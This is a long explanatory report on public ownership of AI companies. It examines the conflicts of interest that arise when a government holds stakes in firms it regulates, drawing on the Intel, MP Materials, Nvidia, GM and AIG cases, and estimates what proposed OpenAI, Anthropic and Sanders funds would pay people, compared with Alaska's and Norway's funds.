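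A sudden, isolated change to the trust would give a better estimate. If a court unexpectedly struck down the trust's right to choose directors, analysts could compare that day's change in Anthropic's share price with the change in similar companies' prices. OpenAI's listing will add a second share price for an AI company with an unusual control structure, but the two companies differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their prices to show whether such control discourages investment.

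## Whether a government can own and regulate the same company

A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would gain if the company's next model sold well, and would also carry out the model's safety review, in which a private shareholder has no say. Critics of public shares expect such a government to regulate the company leniently, favour it over rivals, rescue it if it failed or pressure it for political ends.

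### How a stake could soften a regulator

Suppose officials are deciding whether to delay a model's release by three months. The delay would cut OpenAI's value by 4%, or $50 billion at the November valuation, and prevent accidents with an expected cost of $60 billion to other people. Delay is the better choice even if the officials count every shareholder's loss. But the fall in value would be immediate, while the accidents might never happen or might come after the next election. Suppose the officials therefore count only a third of the accidents' expected cost, or $20 billion, and weigh it against the loss on the public's own shares. They would still order the delay if the public had a 5% stake and stood to lose $2.5 billion, but would release the model if the public had a 50% stake and stood to lose $25 billion.

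The Treasury already collects more corporate tax when companies do well, but this gives it little reason to prefer OpenAI to Google, since it collects about the same whichever of two profitable companies wins a customer. If it owned a stake in only one of them, it would gain more when that company won. Altman's suggestion that every leading AI company give up a 5% stake would remove that incentive, though the government would still gain by protecting all of them from newcomers.

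Mukunda (2026), in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, adds that anyone with a phone can check a share price every day, but it is harder to tell whether the government is regulating well. He recalls Solyndra, a solar company that failed after getting a federal loan guarantee and became an issue in the 2012 election. The same loan office had also backed Tesla but got little political credit for it. If the government owned part of an AI company, politicians would similarly fear being blamed for a fall in its share price.

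Some evidence suggests that governments are lenient towards what they own. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. But governments own and run those facilities outright, so the effect of a small shareholding could be much weaker.

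Supporters of public stakes reply that an owner gets information and influence. A government director might hear about a rushed release before any inspector did. This advantage is limited because directors normally have to keep board papers confidential, and a law could require companies to give regulators the same documents. A better reply is that a government can assign ownership and regulation to different officials. In Norway, the trade ministry holds the state's two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor, while the energy ministry and a separate safety authority regulate the industry.

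### Intel: grants turned into shares

The Trump administration has made ownership deals worth over $50 billion in total with more than 20 large American companies, according to a count cited in Dagens PS's *Ge Trump 10 procent*. The Intel stake is the best documented.

The Biden administration promised Intel up to $11 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the new administration stopped the rest to renegotiate. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) sets out the deal that followed in August. The government would pay $5.7 billion quickly and another $3.2 billion as Intel did work under Secure Enclave, a programme for military chips. Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company, at an average price of $20.47.

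Intel called this an $8.9 billion investment, but all of the money came from grants it had already won. The shares were worth about $10.7 billion at the market price.

The government also gave up some of its power to supervise how Intel used the money. It dropped the construction and production milestones attached to the $5.7 billion, as Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. According to Notebookcheck, the government also gave up its rights to claw back earlier grants and to share in the profits from them. As a shareholder, it can no longer withhold money if Intel fails to build the factories, as it could have if it had paid by milestone.

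#### An offer that Intel could refuse

On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met him four days later and kept his job. David Shapiro, the Commerce Department lawyer whom Trump later put on U.S. Steel's board, then told Intel that the government wanted a tenth of its stock. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports, from board records disclosed in a shareholder's lawsuit, that Shapiro acknowledged that the directors could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict and mentioned the value of having a friend in the administration. The directors found the terms unattractive but approved them within days.

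Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won improvements, including immediate payment of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows the deal. The court has not settled either point. If the shareholder's account is right, the government used powers it already had to get the shares, whereas the usual worry about public ownership is that a government will become a lenient regulator after it buys shares.

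Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said at the time that the government would stay out of Intel's business and was not picking winners, according to Reporter.gr's *Χάσετ*. The contract partly supports him, since the government has no board seat and must vote for the board's nominees and recommendations, except where a proposal would breach the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with Washington.

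That rule limits the government's influence, but it also protects Intel's managers. If all shareholders vote and the government votes its full 9.9% for the board, the board needs only 44.5% of the other votes to win. If the government instead had to split its votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders, its votes would not change the result.

Intel also warned investors that a government shareholder might cause trouble abroad, where the company made 76% of its 2024 revenue. An AI company could have the same problem. Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports* quotes an analyst who expects customers in Europe and Asia to question the neutrality of American models, and other governments to demand similar stakes.

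#### What the stake is worth

Intel's shares fell from $142.35 on 30 June 2026 to $62.54 by 1 December. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) values the government's holding at $61.7 billion on the first date and $27.1 billion on the second.

Both figures include shares that the government did not yet own. Intel put 158.7 million of the 433.3 million shares into escrow, to release at $20 each as it receives the Secure Enclave payments. It released about 24 million of these in the first nine months of 2026. Together with the shares Intel issued at closing, that gave the government at least 299 million, worth about $18.7 billion on 1 December. The government must pay for most of the rest before it receives them.

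The escrow creates an odd conflict of interest. If some Secure Enclave payments have not reached Intel when its eligibility ends, whatever the reason, the government gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half. For each share still in escrow, with Intel's price at P, the government's gain is:

P − 20 if it pays, or P ÷ 2 if it does not

The government makes more money by paying Intel than by withholding the payments only if Intel's share price is above $40. At roughly $25, the price on the day of the deal, withholding them would have made it more money. The government also wants the chips, which gives it another reason to pay. But the department that helps to decide whether Intel has met its conditions should not profit from finding that Intel hasn't.

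### MP Materials: owner, lender and guaranteed buyer

In July 2025 the Defense Department bought $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine. The stock converts into ordinary shares at $30.03 each, and a ten-year warrant lets the department buy more at the same price. Together, the stock and the warrant could give the department about 15% of the company.

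The department also promised a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for ten years for the company's main product, a mixture of two metals used in magnets. The market price was then near $60, so the department would owe $50 a kilogram, or $150 million a year on 3,000 tonnes. Once a new magnet factory is running, the department will receive 30% of the gains when the price is above the minimum. It also agreed to lend $150 million and to ensure buyers for all of the new factory's magnets for ten years.

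Within days, Apple announced a $500 million deal to buy magnets from MP Materials. MP Materials also stopped selling to China, which had been its largest market. That suited the government's aim of an American supply chain. Taxpayers can also share in the company's success instead of only subsidising it.

But the department is now paying to raise the value of its own shares. If it owns 15%, it recovers at most about 15 cents of each dollar it spends on the price guarantee, so the subsidy makes sense only for military reasons. The stake could still affect later decisions. A new American mine without a guarantee would compete with a company the Pentagon partly owns, and Pentagon officials would help decide whether to give the new mine a guarantee too.

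### A share of chip sales to China

A government can have a financial interest in a company's sales without owning shares in it. In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. Fortune (2025) reported that the government never wrote the 15% share into a regulation, and that Nvidia warned any demand for the money could lead to lawsuits. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of the chips under those licences, so the government's share would have been about $9 million.

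The next version used a tariff. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. A factory in Taiwan makes these chips, and the new export rule required them to pass through the United States for testing. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres, according to the White House proclamation. The government could then collect money on chips bound for China by taxing them when they entered the United States.

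This arrangement gives the government a conflict of interest. If selling a chip to the Chinese army would be dangerous, a 25% duty does not make the sale safe. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists other conditions that address the danger directly, including checks on buyers and a limit on the number shipped. The duty adds only revenue, which might tempt officials to approve more sales.

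So far the money has not stopped the government from tightening its rules. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the government had received 25% of every sale, it would have collected $600 million, though the actual amount was probably lower because not all the chips were H200s. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres abroad, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The next day Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. A few hundred million dollars is a small sum for the American government, so this case is weak evidence of what it would do to protect a $600 billion stake.

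#### Influence without shares

Trump also influenced who runs Nvidia without needing a shareholder's vote. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 11 November 2026 after disclosures about his private life raised security questions. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, then reinstated him within a week. *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*, by Boyle, Green and Trentmann, reports that Trump told CNBC he had spoken to the directors "directly and indirectly". According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, he also said his administration had given them assurances about national security, although official investigations were still open.

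Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* cites a Reuters report that lawmakers were concerned about the president owning Nvidia shares, which rose about 31% that day. The federal law that stops officials from acting on matters affecting their own investments does not cover the president. Strict rules for a public fund would not have prevented any of this, because the president's power came from his office, not from a stake in the company.

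### General Motors and AIG

The US government became the main owner of the carmaker General Motors and the insurer AIG during the financial crisis. It has since sold both stakes, so the full record of its ownership is available.

| | General Motors | AIG |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | $49.5 billion | Up to $182 billion committed |
| Largest public stake | 61% | 92% |
| Who voted the shares | The Treasury | Three independent trustees, then the Treasury from January 2011 |
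| Last shares sold | December 2013 | December 2012 |
| Result for the public | A loss of more than $10 billion | A gain of about $22.7 billion, including interest and fees |

The Treasury promised to vote its GM shares only on the choice of directors and on major events such as mergers. It mostly kept that promise and left decisions about cars to GM's managers. But the government had already forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, as a condition of its help. Politicians also influenced GM without using the government's votes. Barney Frank, a powerful congressman, telephoned GM's new chief executive and persuaded the company to delay closing a parts warehouse in Frank's district.

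The clearest case of leniency involved tax. American law limits a company's use of old losses to reduce its tax bill after a large change of ownership. The Treasury announced that this limit would not apply when it sold shares in companies it had rescued. In *Can the Treasury Exempt Its Own Companies from Tax?* (2011), Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen put GM's unused losses at $45 billion, which could save the company nearly $16 billion at the 35% tax rate of the time. As the tax authority, the Treasury had therefore raised the value of shares it was about to sell. The loss in the table understates what the GM rescue cost the public because it leaves out this tax break.

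Evidence on safety is harder to interpret. GM began to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Federal safety officials had considered an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but did not open one either time. The 2010 decision fits the theory that a government protects its own company, but officials had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any of GM.

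AIG's former largest shareholder challenged the government's right to take the stake. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the central bank had no authority to demand shares in return for a loan, but awarded no damages. An appeals court set that finding aside in 2017 because the shareholder had no right to bring the claim. This left open the question of when an agency may demand shares for its help, which the Intel lawsuit now raises under a different law.

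### Would a stake lead to a rescue?

Mukunda suspects that OpenAI offered its 5% partly to get a government backstop. He points to the company's operating loss of about $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, and to its $1.4 trillion of computing commitments.

OpenAI's finances now look stronger in some respects. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about three-quarters of the total for 2025, and its valuation has risen by almost half since March. Its loss per dollar of revenue has fallen from about $1.60 to $1.10, although the newer figure is adjusted to exclude some costs. Its total losses in dollars are larger, however. At the third-quarter rate of loss, the $137 billion it raised or secured in its two rounds of 2026 would last about three years, but the cash burn it projected in July is about twice that sum. OpenAI does not need a rescue today, but it still depends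 on continued funding from investors.

Anthropic is in less danger of running out of money soon. The listing and private share sale raised about $105 billion before fees, and it is close to breaking even. Its spending commitments are the larger risk, since they equal 11 years of revenue at October's pace.

If either company could not pay, the suppliers building its data centres and the banks that lend to them would be hurt first. The government might step in to protect those businesses whether or not it owned shares. It owned no shares in GM or AIG before it rescued them, and in April 2026 Trump was considering a rescue of Spirit Airlines, according to Bloomberg's *US government stake in Intel has jumped 300% to US$36 billion*. The loss on a 5% stake in OpenAI would be a small part of the losses officials would worry about.

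The government might also not need to rescue a single failed laboratory, because another company could rent its data centres and serve its customers as long as demand for AI stayed strong. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for this reason. The argument fails if demand collapses, because every laboratory would then be in trouble at once and nobody would want the data centres.

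A public stake would affect how a government rescues a company more than whether it attempts a rescue. GM's bankruptcy wiped out its old shareholders while the factories kept running. If the government had already owned half the shares, it would have had to wipe out its own investment, and its political opponents would have called that a loss to taxpayers. It might have preferred to put money into the old company, which would also have saved the private shareholders. The same pressure exists at Intel. Within days of the deal, Hindustan Times' *Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump* suggested that Trump would have to find more ways to help the company.

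### Which safeguards have worked?

**Non-voting shares** stop the state from using a vote to run a company, but not from favouring some companies over others. In 2008 and 2009 the Treasury bought shares in about 700 banks. The shares generally let it vote on directors only if a bank missed six dividends, and it rarely interfered in the banks' management. But the finance scholars Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that banks with political connections had been more likely to get the money.

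The retirement fund for federal employees holds hundreds of billions of dollars of American shares through index funds, which buy every company on a list. The law forbids officials to vote these shares, and the government regulates most of the companies without any obvious difficulty. The fund is still open to political pressure over what it buys. In 2020 it dropped a plan to invest in an index that included Chinese companies after the White House objected.

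An **independent manager** worked fairly well at AIG. Three trustees voted the public's shares while the central bank acted as lender, so different people did the two jobs. But the trustees held the stake for the Treasury's benefit, and independent voting does not stop a treasury secretary from caring about the share price. If a government held a stake in an AI company, barring the manager from discussing pending safety decisions with regulators would help.

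Norway's oil fund is often the model for an independent public investor. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. But it invests only abroad, so Norwegian officials do not regulate most of the companies whose shares it holds. If an American fund owned 5% of every American AI laboratory, the same government would own shares in the laboratories and regulate them.

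Fixed voting rules at GM worked as intended for most purposes but did not limit informal pressure. Disclosure can help with that if it covers contacts between officials and the company. Norway's fund publishes its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. Intel published the main terms of its deal within days, but investors learned of Shapiro's warning only because a shareholder sued. A public record of every contact between officials and a part-owned company would have revealed the warning much sooner.

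A **ban on rescue** has the worst record. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, stated on their bonds that the government did not guarantee them, but investors assumed it would pay anyway. In September 2008 the government took over both companies, and it eventually put in about $190 billion. Congress can repeal a ban in an emergency, and suppliers who expect it to do so will keep lending. A law that cancelled all shares, including the public's, before any rescue money went in would be easier to keep, because the government could still save the data centres without bailing out the shareholders.

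## How much money would reach whom

In July 2026, the press reported that Sam Altman had offered the US government 5% of OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the March valuation of $852 billion. Divided equally among 340 million Americans, that would be about $125 each. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year would send each person about $5 a year.

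### The claims on one scale

The table applies the same 4% to every claim, although nobody has set that rate for any of them. It lies between the 3% that guides spending from Norway's oil fund and Alaska's 5%. The $800 billion comes from *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, in which Hill and Menke, two advocates of wider share ownership, valued 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. For Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, the table uses the record share price of $122.18 on 3 December, from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. For the OpenAI Foundation, it uses the roughly 22% stake left after the 2026 funding rounds, excluding the foundation's warrant.

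| Claim | Value | Per American | Per American each year at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, March valuation | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI, November valuation | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $104 billion | $305 | $12 |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | $275 billion | $809 | $32 |
| 5% of six large firms | $800 billion | $2,350 | $94 |
| Sanders fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 |

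These claims overlap, so their values can't simply be added together. The Sanders bill, for example, would roughly halve the percentage that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund each own. Neither the foundation nor the fund has promised to pay individuals.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders suggests paying everyone $1,000 a year from the $7 trillion fund. This would take about $340 billion a year, or 4.9% of the fund, which is nearly all of the 5% that the bill would authorise. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, according to Roll Call. Since the fund would own only half of the shares, the companies would have to pay $680 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $340 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

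The bill would still move a great deal of wealth. According to The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?*, the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares. If AI shares follow that pattern and foreigners own none, each person in the other 90% would lose about $1,600 of stock on average and gain a claim on $20,600 of the fund. A 5% stake in the same companies would redistribute a tenth as much.

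### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid so far

A rich charity can still give away little. The OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equal about 12 cents per American, or 0.03% of the shares' value.

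The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. A 4% payout on its current stake would be $11 billion a year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation has also promised $25 billion without setting a deadline. Paying that out at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

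The foundation has started slowly because its wealth is in a company whose shares aren't publicly traded, and because until 2025 it ran a small grants programme, which gave away $7.6 million in 2024. But no law requires it to speed up. American private foundations must distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, but OpenAI's non-profit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, and the rule doesn't cover public charities.

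### What a fall in share prices would do

The value of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund moved by tens of billions of dollars in the company's first two weeks on the stock market. The shares touched $115.10 on 19 November, when the fund was worth $288 per American. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November during a slump in technology stocks, which cut the fund to $185 per American. Eight days later the shares reached their record, and the fund was worth $305 per American. The record price was within 2% of the first threshold at which Anthropic's board may add to the fund.

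A falling market can also affect an unlisted company. Before Anthropic's listing, OpenAI hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but it scaled back its plans as AI shares fell, according to UNN's *AI giant OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion*. The $1.25 trillion valuation it accepted was still well above its March valuation, but it made a 5% stake worth $7.5 billion less than the target would have, or $22 less per American.

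The next table shows the yearly payment per American if every company in a fund fell in value by about 36%, as Anthropic did between 19 and 25 November, and if every company tripled in value.

| Claim | After a 36% fall | At the values above | If values tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, November valuation | $5 | $7 | $22 |
| 5% of six large firms | $60 | $94 | $282 |
| Sanders fund | $528 | $824 | $2,471 |

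Growth alone would not turn a 5% stake into a substantial income. For a 4% payout to reach $1,000 a person, the stake would have to be worth $8.5 trillion and the companies $170 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. A small stake could still pay for a useful programme, but it would not replace wages.

A fund can soften the effect of a crash on its payments by basing them on its average value over several years. Suppose the Sanders fund is worth $7 trillion for four years and then drops by 36% in the fifth. A payment of 4% of the latest value falls from $824 to $528 a person, while a payment of 4% of the five-year average falls only to $764. If the fund's value stays low, the average continues to fall, and so do the payments.

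### How Alaska turns oil into cheques

OpenAI's reported model for the public stake is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaskans created the fund by constitutional amendment in 1976. It held more than $91.2 billion at the end of May 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners. The constitution requires the state to deposit at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties in the fund, which invests them in shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world, so it no longer depends on the price of oil. Legislators may spend the fund's earnings but not the principal.

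Since 2018, a state law has limited the yearly withdrawal to about 5% of the fund's average value over five years. Legislators divide the money between public services, which get most of it, and a dividend for residents. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate summary of the Sanders bill. Paying it to about 600,000 people took less than a fifth of the withdrawal.

This makes Alaska an awkward precedent for Sanders's promise. Alaska's fund holds about $123,000 for each resident, six times what Sanders's fund would hold for each American, yet its latest cheque was no bigger than the one he proposes. Cheques from a national fund would face the same competition from schools, hospitals and tax cuts.

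Politicians have repeatedly fought over Alaska's dividend. An older state law sets it by a formula based on the fund's earnings, which would have paid about $2,050 per person in 2016. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money that year because falling oil prices had created a budget deficit. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former senators and lost in 2017, when Alaska's Supreme Court held that the dividend needs an appropriation like any other spending. The state constitution protects the fund, but politicians decide the dividend each year, and since the ruling legislators have mostly paid less than the formula would.

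Wielechowski told The Intercept (2018) that the dividend was "certainly the most popular political program in Alaska". Universal Asset Owners argues that this popularity is the model's main strength, because households will defend a cheque more readily than an abstract share of national wealth. It adds that an AI dividend would create a group of voters who want AI companies to be profitable.

A safety rule that delays a model could lower the public's payments, which is a drawback for anyone who wants strict rules, though probably a small one. If a delay cut the value of the Sanders fund by 4%, each American's yearly payment would fall by $33. Few people would oppose a safety rule over that amount, but a company could advertise it as a cut to everyone's cheque.

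### Why Norway sends no cheques

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global had assets of about $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 for each Norwegian, according to Hill and Menke. The fund pays nothing directly to citizens. The state deposits all of its net income from oil and gas in the fund, and parliament transfers back enough to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget.

A guideline from 2001 limits those transfers, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. At the fund's present size, 3% is $66 billion a year, or almost $12,000 per resident, which Norwegians receive as hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes. The guideline is a political agreement, so a government may spend more in a recession, as it did in 2020. Under the guideline, spending can also rise when foreign stock markets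 boom, whether or not Norway needs the money.

Hill and Menke say that the fund's returns now contribute more to Norway's budget than oil profits do. The comparison is loose because oil income goes into the fund before any of it reaches the budget, but the fund's investments have become a major source of public money.

American states with oil wealth have mostly used it to fund public services, as Norway does, rather than send residents cheques, as Alaska does. Texas and New Mexico have used their funds mainly for education, Fortune (2026) reports. A family with children at school may gain more from education spending than from a cheque, while a retired couple may gain less.

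Both Alaska and Norway convert a risky local resource into money and invest it in thousands of companies. Norway's fund, which pays for public services, also invests only abroad, so a slump at home need not damage it. A fund of AI shares would start with the risky asset itself. To diversify, it would have to sell shares, and each sale would reduce its votes and possibly the price of its remaining shares.

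A fund meant to insure people against lost wages should hold more AI shares than one meant to provide steady income. Legislators would have to choose between these purposes before writing the investment rules.

### What the dividend did to work and poverty

Alaska has paid a dividend since 1982, which gives economists an unusually long record of universal cash payments. The best-known study is Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu's *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). No other state was an obvious comparison, so they used federal household surveys to compare Alaska with a weighted mix of states whose employment had closely matched Alaska's before 1982.

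Employment in Alaska stayed about the same as in the artificial twin, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people work less when they receive money, but that the extra spending creates jobs in shops and services. They found some support for this, since employment looked weaker in industries that sell mainly outside the state. Because only one state receives the dividend, an Alaskan oil boom or bust could still distort the comparison.

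A later study by Andrew Bibler and two colleagues used changes in the size of the dividend to estimate its effects in the months around each payment. It found that the dividend increased employers' demand for workers but made some people less willing to work, with a small net reduction in work. The two studies differ on whether the effect is zero or slightly negative, but neither found that a payment of this size makes people stop working in large numbers.

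The dividend's effect on poverty is easier to see. *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), by Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, compared household incomes with and without the dividend. It estimated that the dividend lifted 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year, in a state of about 740,000 people. This is possible because children receive the dividend too. A $1,000 dividend gives a family of four $4,000, which is roughly an eighth of the federal poverty line. The method assumes that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which is reasonable if the employment studies are right.

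These results are useful for judging a fund of the size Sanders proposes. They are of little use for judging payments meant to replace a salary, or a 5% stake in the six firms, which would give a family of four about $376 a year. The median full-time US worker earns around $1,200 a week, so even the full $1,000 is less than a week's pay.

### Spending the shares or keeping them

Hill and Menke describe Altman's plan as a fund that the government would spend down. In their example, the Treasury receives $800 billion of shares and sells a tenth of them each year. If the shares rise by 10% a year, the sales bring in about $1.4 trillion over ten years, and then the fund is empty. Hill and Menke instead want a permanent fund that spends only its returns.

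With the same growth, a fund that kept its shares and paid out 4% a year would pay much less at first, about $455 billion in the first ten years, but would then still own $1.38 trillion of shares. Its total payments would overtake the other fund's in the 22nd year. Spending the shares quickly makes sense if AI causes a short, severe disruption, or if the shares are in a bubble. Keeping them makes sense if AI causes a lasting shift of income from workers to owners.

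Altman may not want to empty the fund. The press reports compare his idea to Alaska's fund, which keeps its principal, and describe the talks as conceptual.

Under Hill and Menke's own plan, which has little to do with AI companies, the Treasury would borrow $200 billion a month for ten years, $24 trillion in all, and buy index funds that track the American stock market. They expect the investments to reach $45 trillion. After repaying the $24 trillion, the government would have $21 trillion left, which could provide $2.1 trillion a year.

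Those figures are too optimistic. Monthly purchases that earn 10% a year would grow to about $40 trillion, not $45 trillion. The government would also owe interest. At the 4.5% that Hill and Menke use, the debt with interest would reach about $30 trillion, leaving the fund roughly $10 trillion. A 4% payout on that would be $400 billion a year, or nearly $1,200 per American. Spending 10%, as they propose, would leave nothing to protect the fund against inflation or a crash.

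Even this smaller sum depends on shares beating government bonds by a wide margin. The S&P 500 lost money between the end of 1999 and the end of 2009, even with dividends included, contrary to Hill's claim in The Fulcrum that American index funds have always risen over any period of five to ten years. A fund that borrowed to buy shares could end such a decade with more debt than assets. Donated shares can also lose their value, but without leaving the fund in debt.

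Truman (2025), a former Treasury official, agrees that the United States needs more public investment but thinks a sovereign wealth fund is not the best way to provide it. Congress can raise a tax or borrow to build housing or repair Social Security without also betting on the stock market.

### Who counts as the public

The choice of recipients can change the payment per person far more than a boom or crash in AI shares. A 5% stake in the six firms might pay $32 billion a year, which is divided in five ways below.

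| Recipients | Rough number | Each receives per year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who lose their jobs, if one job in ten disappears | 16 million | $2,000 |
| Californians | 39 million | $820 |
| Everyone in the United States | 340 million | $94 |
| People worldwide living on less than $3 a day | 800 million | $40 |
| Everyone in the world | 8.3 billion | $4 |

In its policy paper, OpenAI describes a stake for "every citizen". According to its summary, the Sanders bill would make its first payments to "everyone in America", which would include millions of residents who are not citizens. A state fund must also define residence. Alaska first planned to pay people $50 for each year they had lived there since it became a state in 1959, so longtime residents would have received far more than newcomers. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down the plan for treating newer residents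 unequally, and Alaska paid everyone the same amount instead.

Paying only people who lose work would give each of them much more. The Sanders fund's 4% payout, split among 16 million people, would give each $17,500 a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that long-term income support may become necessary for a significant part of the workforce if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He would pay for it with taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and also suggests giving everyone a capital account.

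If payments are meant for people who lose out on work because of AI, it is hard to prove who qualifies. For decades, a US federal programme helped workers who lost their jobs to imports, but only after officials had certified that trade was an important cause. AI's effect is harder to isolate, because an employer may hire fewer people instead of dismissing anyone, and a graduate who never gets a first job cannot point to one they lost. Ordinary unemployment insurance does not require proof that trade or AI caused the job loss, but US states usually pay it for half a year at most.

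The people who run a charity choose who gets its money. The OpenAI Foundation gave money to more than 200 organisations in 2025 and has prioritised health research and AI's effects on jobs and children. Anthropic has not named the groups that its Public Benefit Fund might pay. Trustees can put money where it does the most good, but people who are left out cannot demand a share. Location can matter too. Anthropic recently gave the city of San Francisco $50 million, according to UA.News, or about $60 per resident, though this money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

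### National or global sharing

Of the main proposals, only the windfall clause pays people worldwide by default. If a company earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $171 billion under the 2020 schedule. That is about $21 for each person on Earth, or about $500 for each American if the United States kept it all.

The strongest argument for sharing across borders is that the same money does more for poorer people. Someone who lives on $3 a day has about $1,100 a year. If the Sanders fund's $280 billion were split equally among the 800 million people who live on less than that, each would get $350, which would raise the income of someone just below $3 a day by almost a third. If the money went to Americans instead, each would get $824, or about 1% of US output per person.

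There is good evidence that poor households use such money well. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 households in randomly selected Kenyan villages. Each dollar increased local economic activity by around $2.50. Households that received nothing also spent more, and prices barely rose.

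Supporters can also use Sanders's own argument against a national fund. If the public deserves a share because AI companies trained their models on everyone's writing and conversation, then Brazilian novelists and Indian programmers have the same claim as American ones. A catastrophic AI accident would also affect people outside the United States.

Congress would have to create the fund, which is one reason to make it national rather than global. Congress answers to American voters, and it is hard to imagine lawmakers taking half of an industry from shareholders and sending most of the proceeds abroad. American taxpayers also paid for much of the research behind AI, and American communities live beside many of the data centres. Other governments can raise their own taxes on AI services. A global fund would also have to deliver money in countries whose governments might steal or block it.

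Recipients abroad would also have trouble enforcing their share. They can't vote in American elections, so a foreign share would be among the first things Congress cut in a bad year. The Trump administration closed the main US foreign aid agency in 2025 with little electoral risk. Even Norway, which gives about 1% of its national income in aid, keeps its oil fund for Norwegians.

A private claim is a more realistic route to global sharing than a state fund, because a company can sign a contract with a distributor that must spend abroad, and a charity whose mission covers all of humanity can spend abroad without a vote in Congress. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 4% a year and sent half of that, about $5.5 billion, to the 800 million poorest people, each would receive about $7 a year. The same money could make a visible difference if it were spent on one country or one disease.
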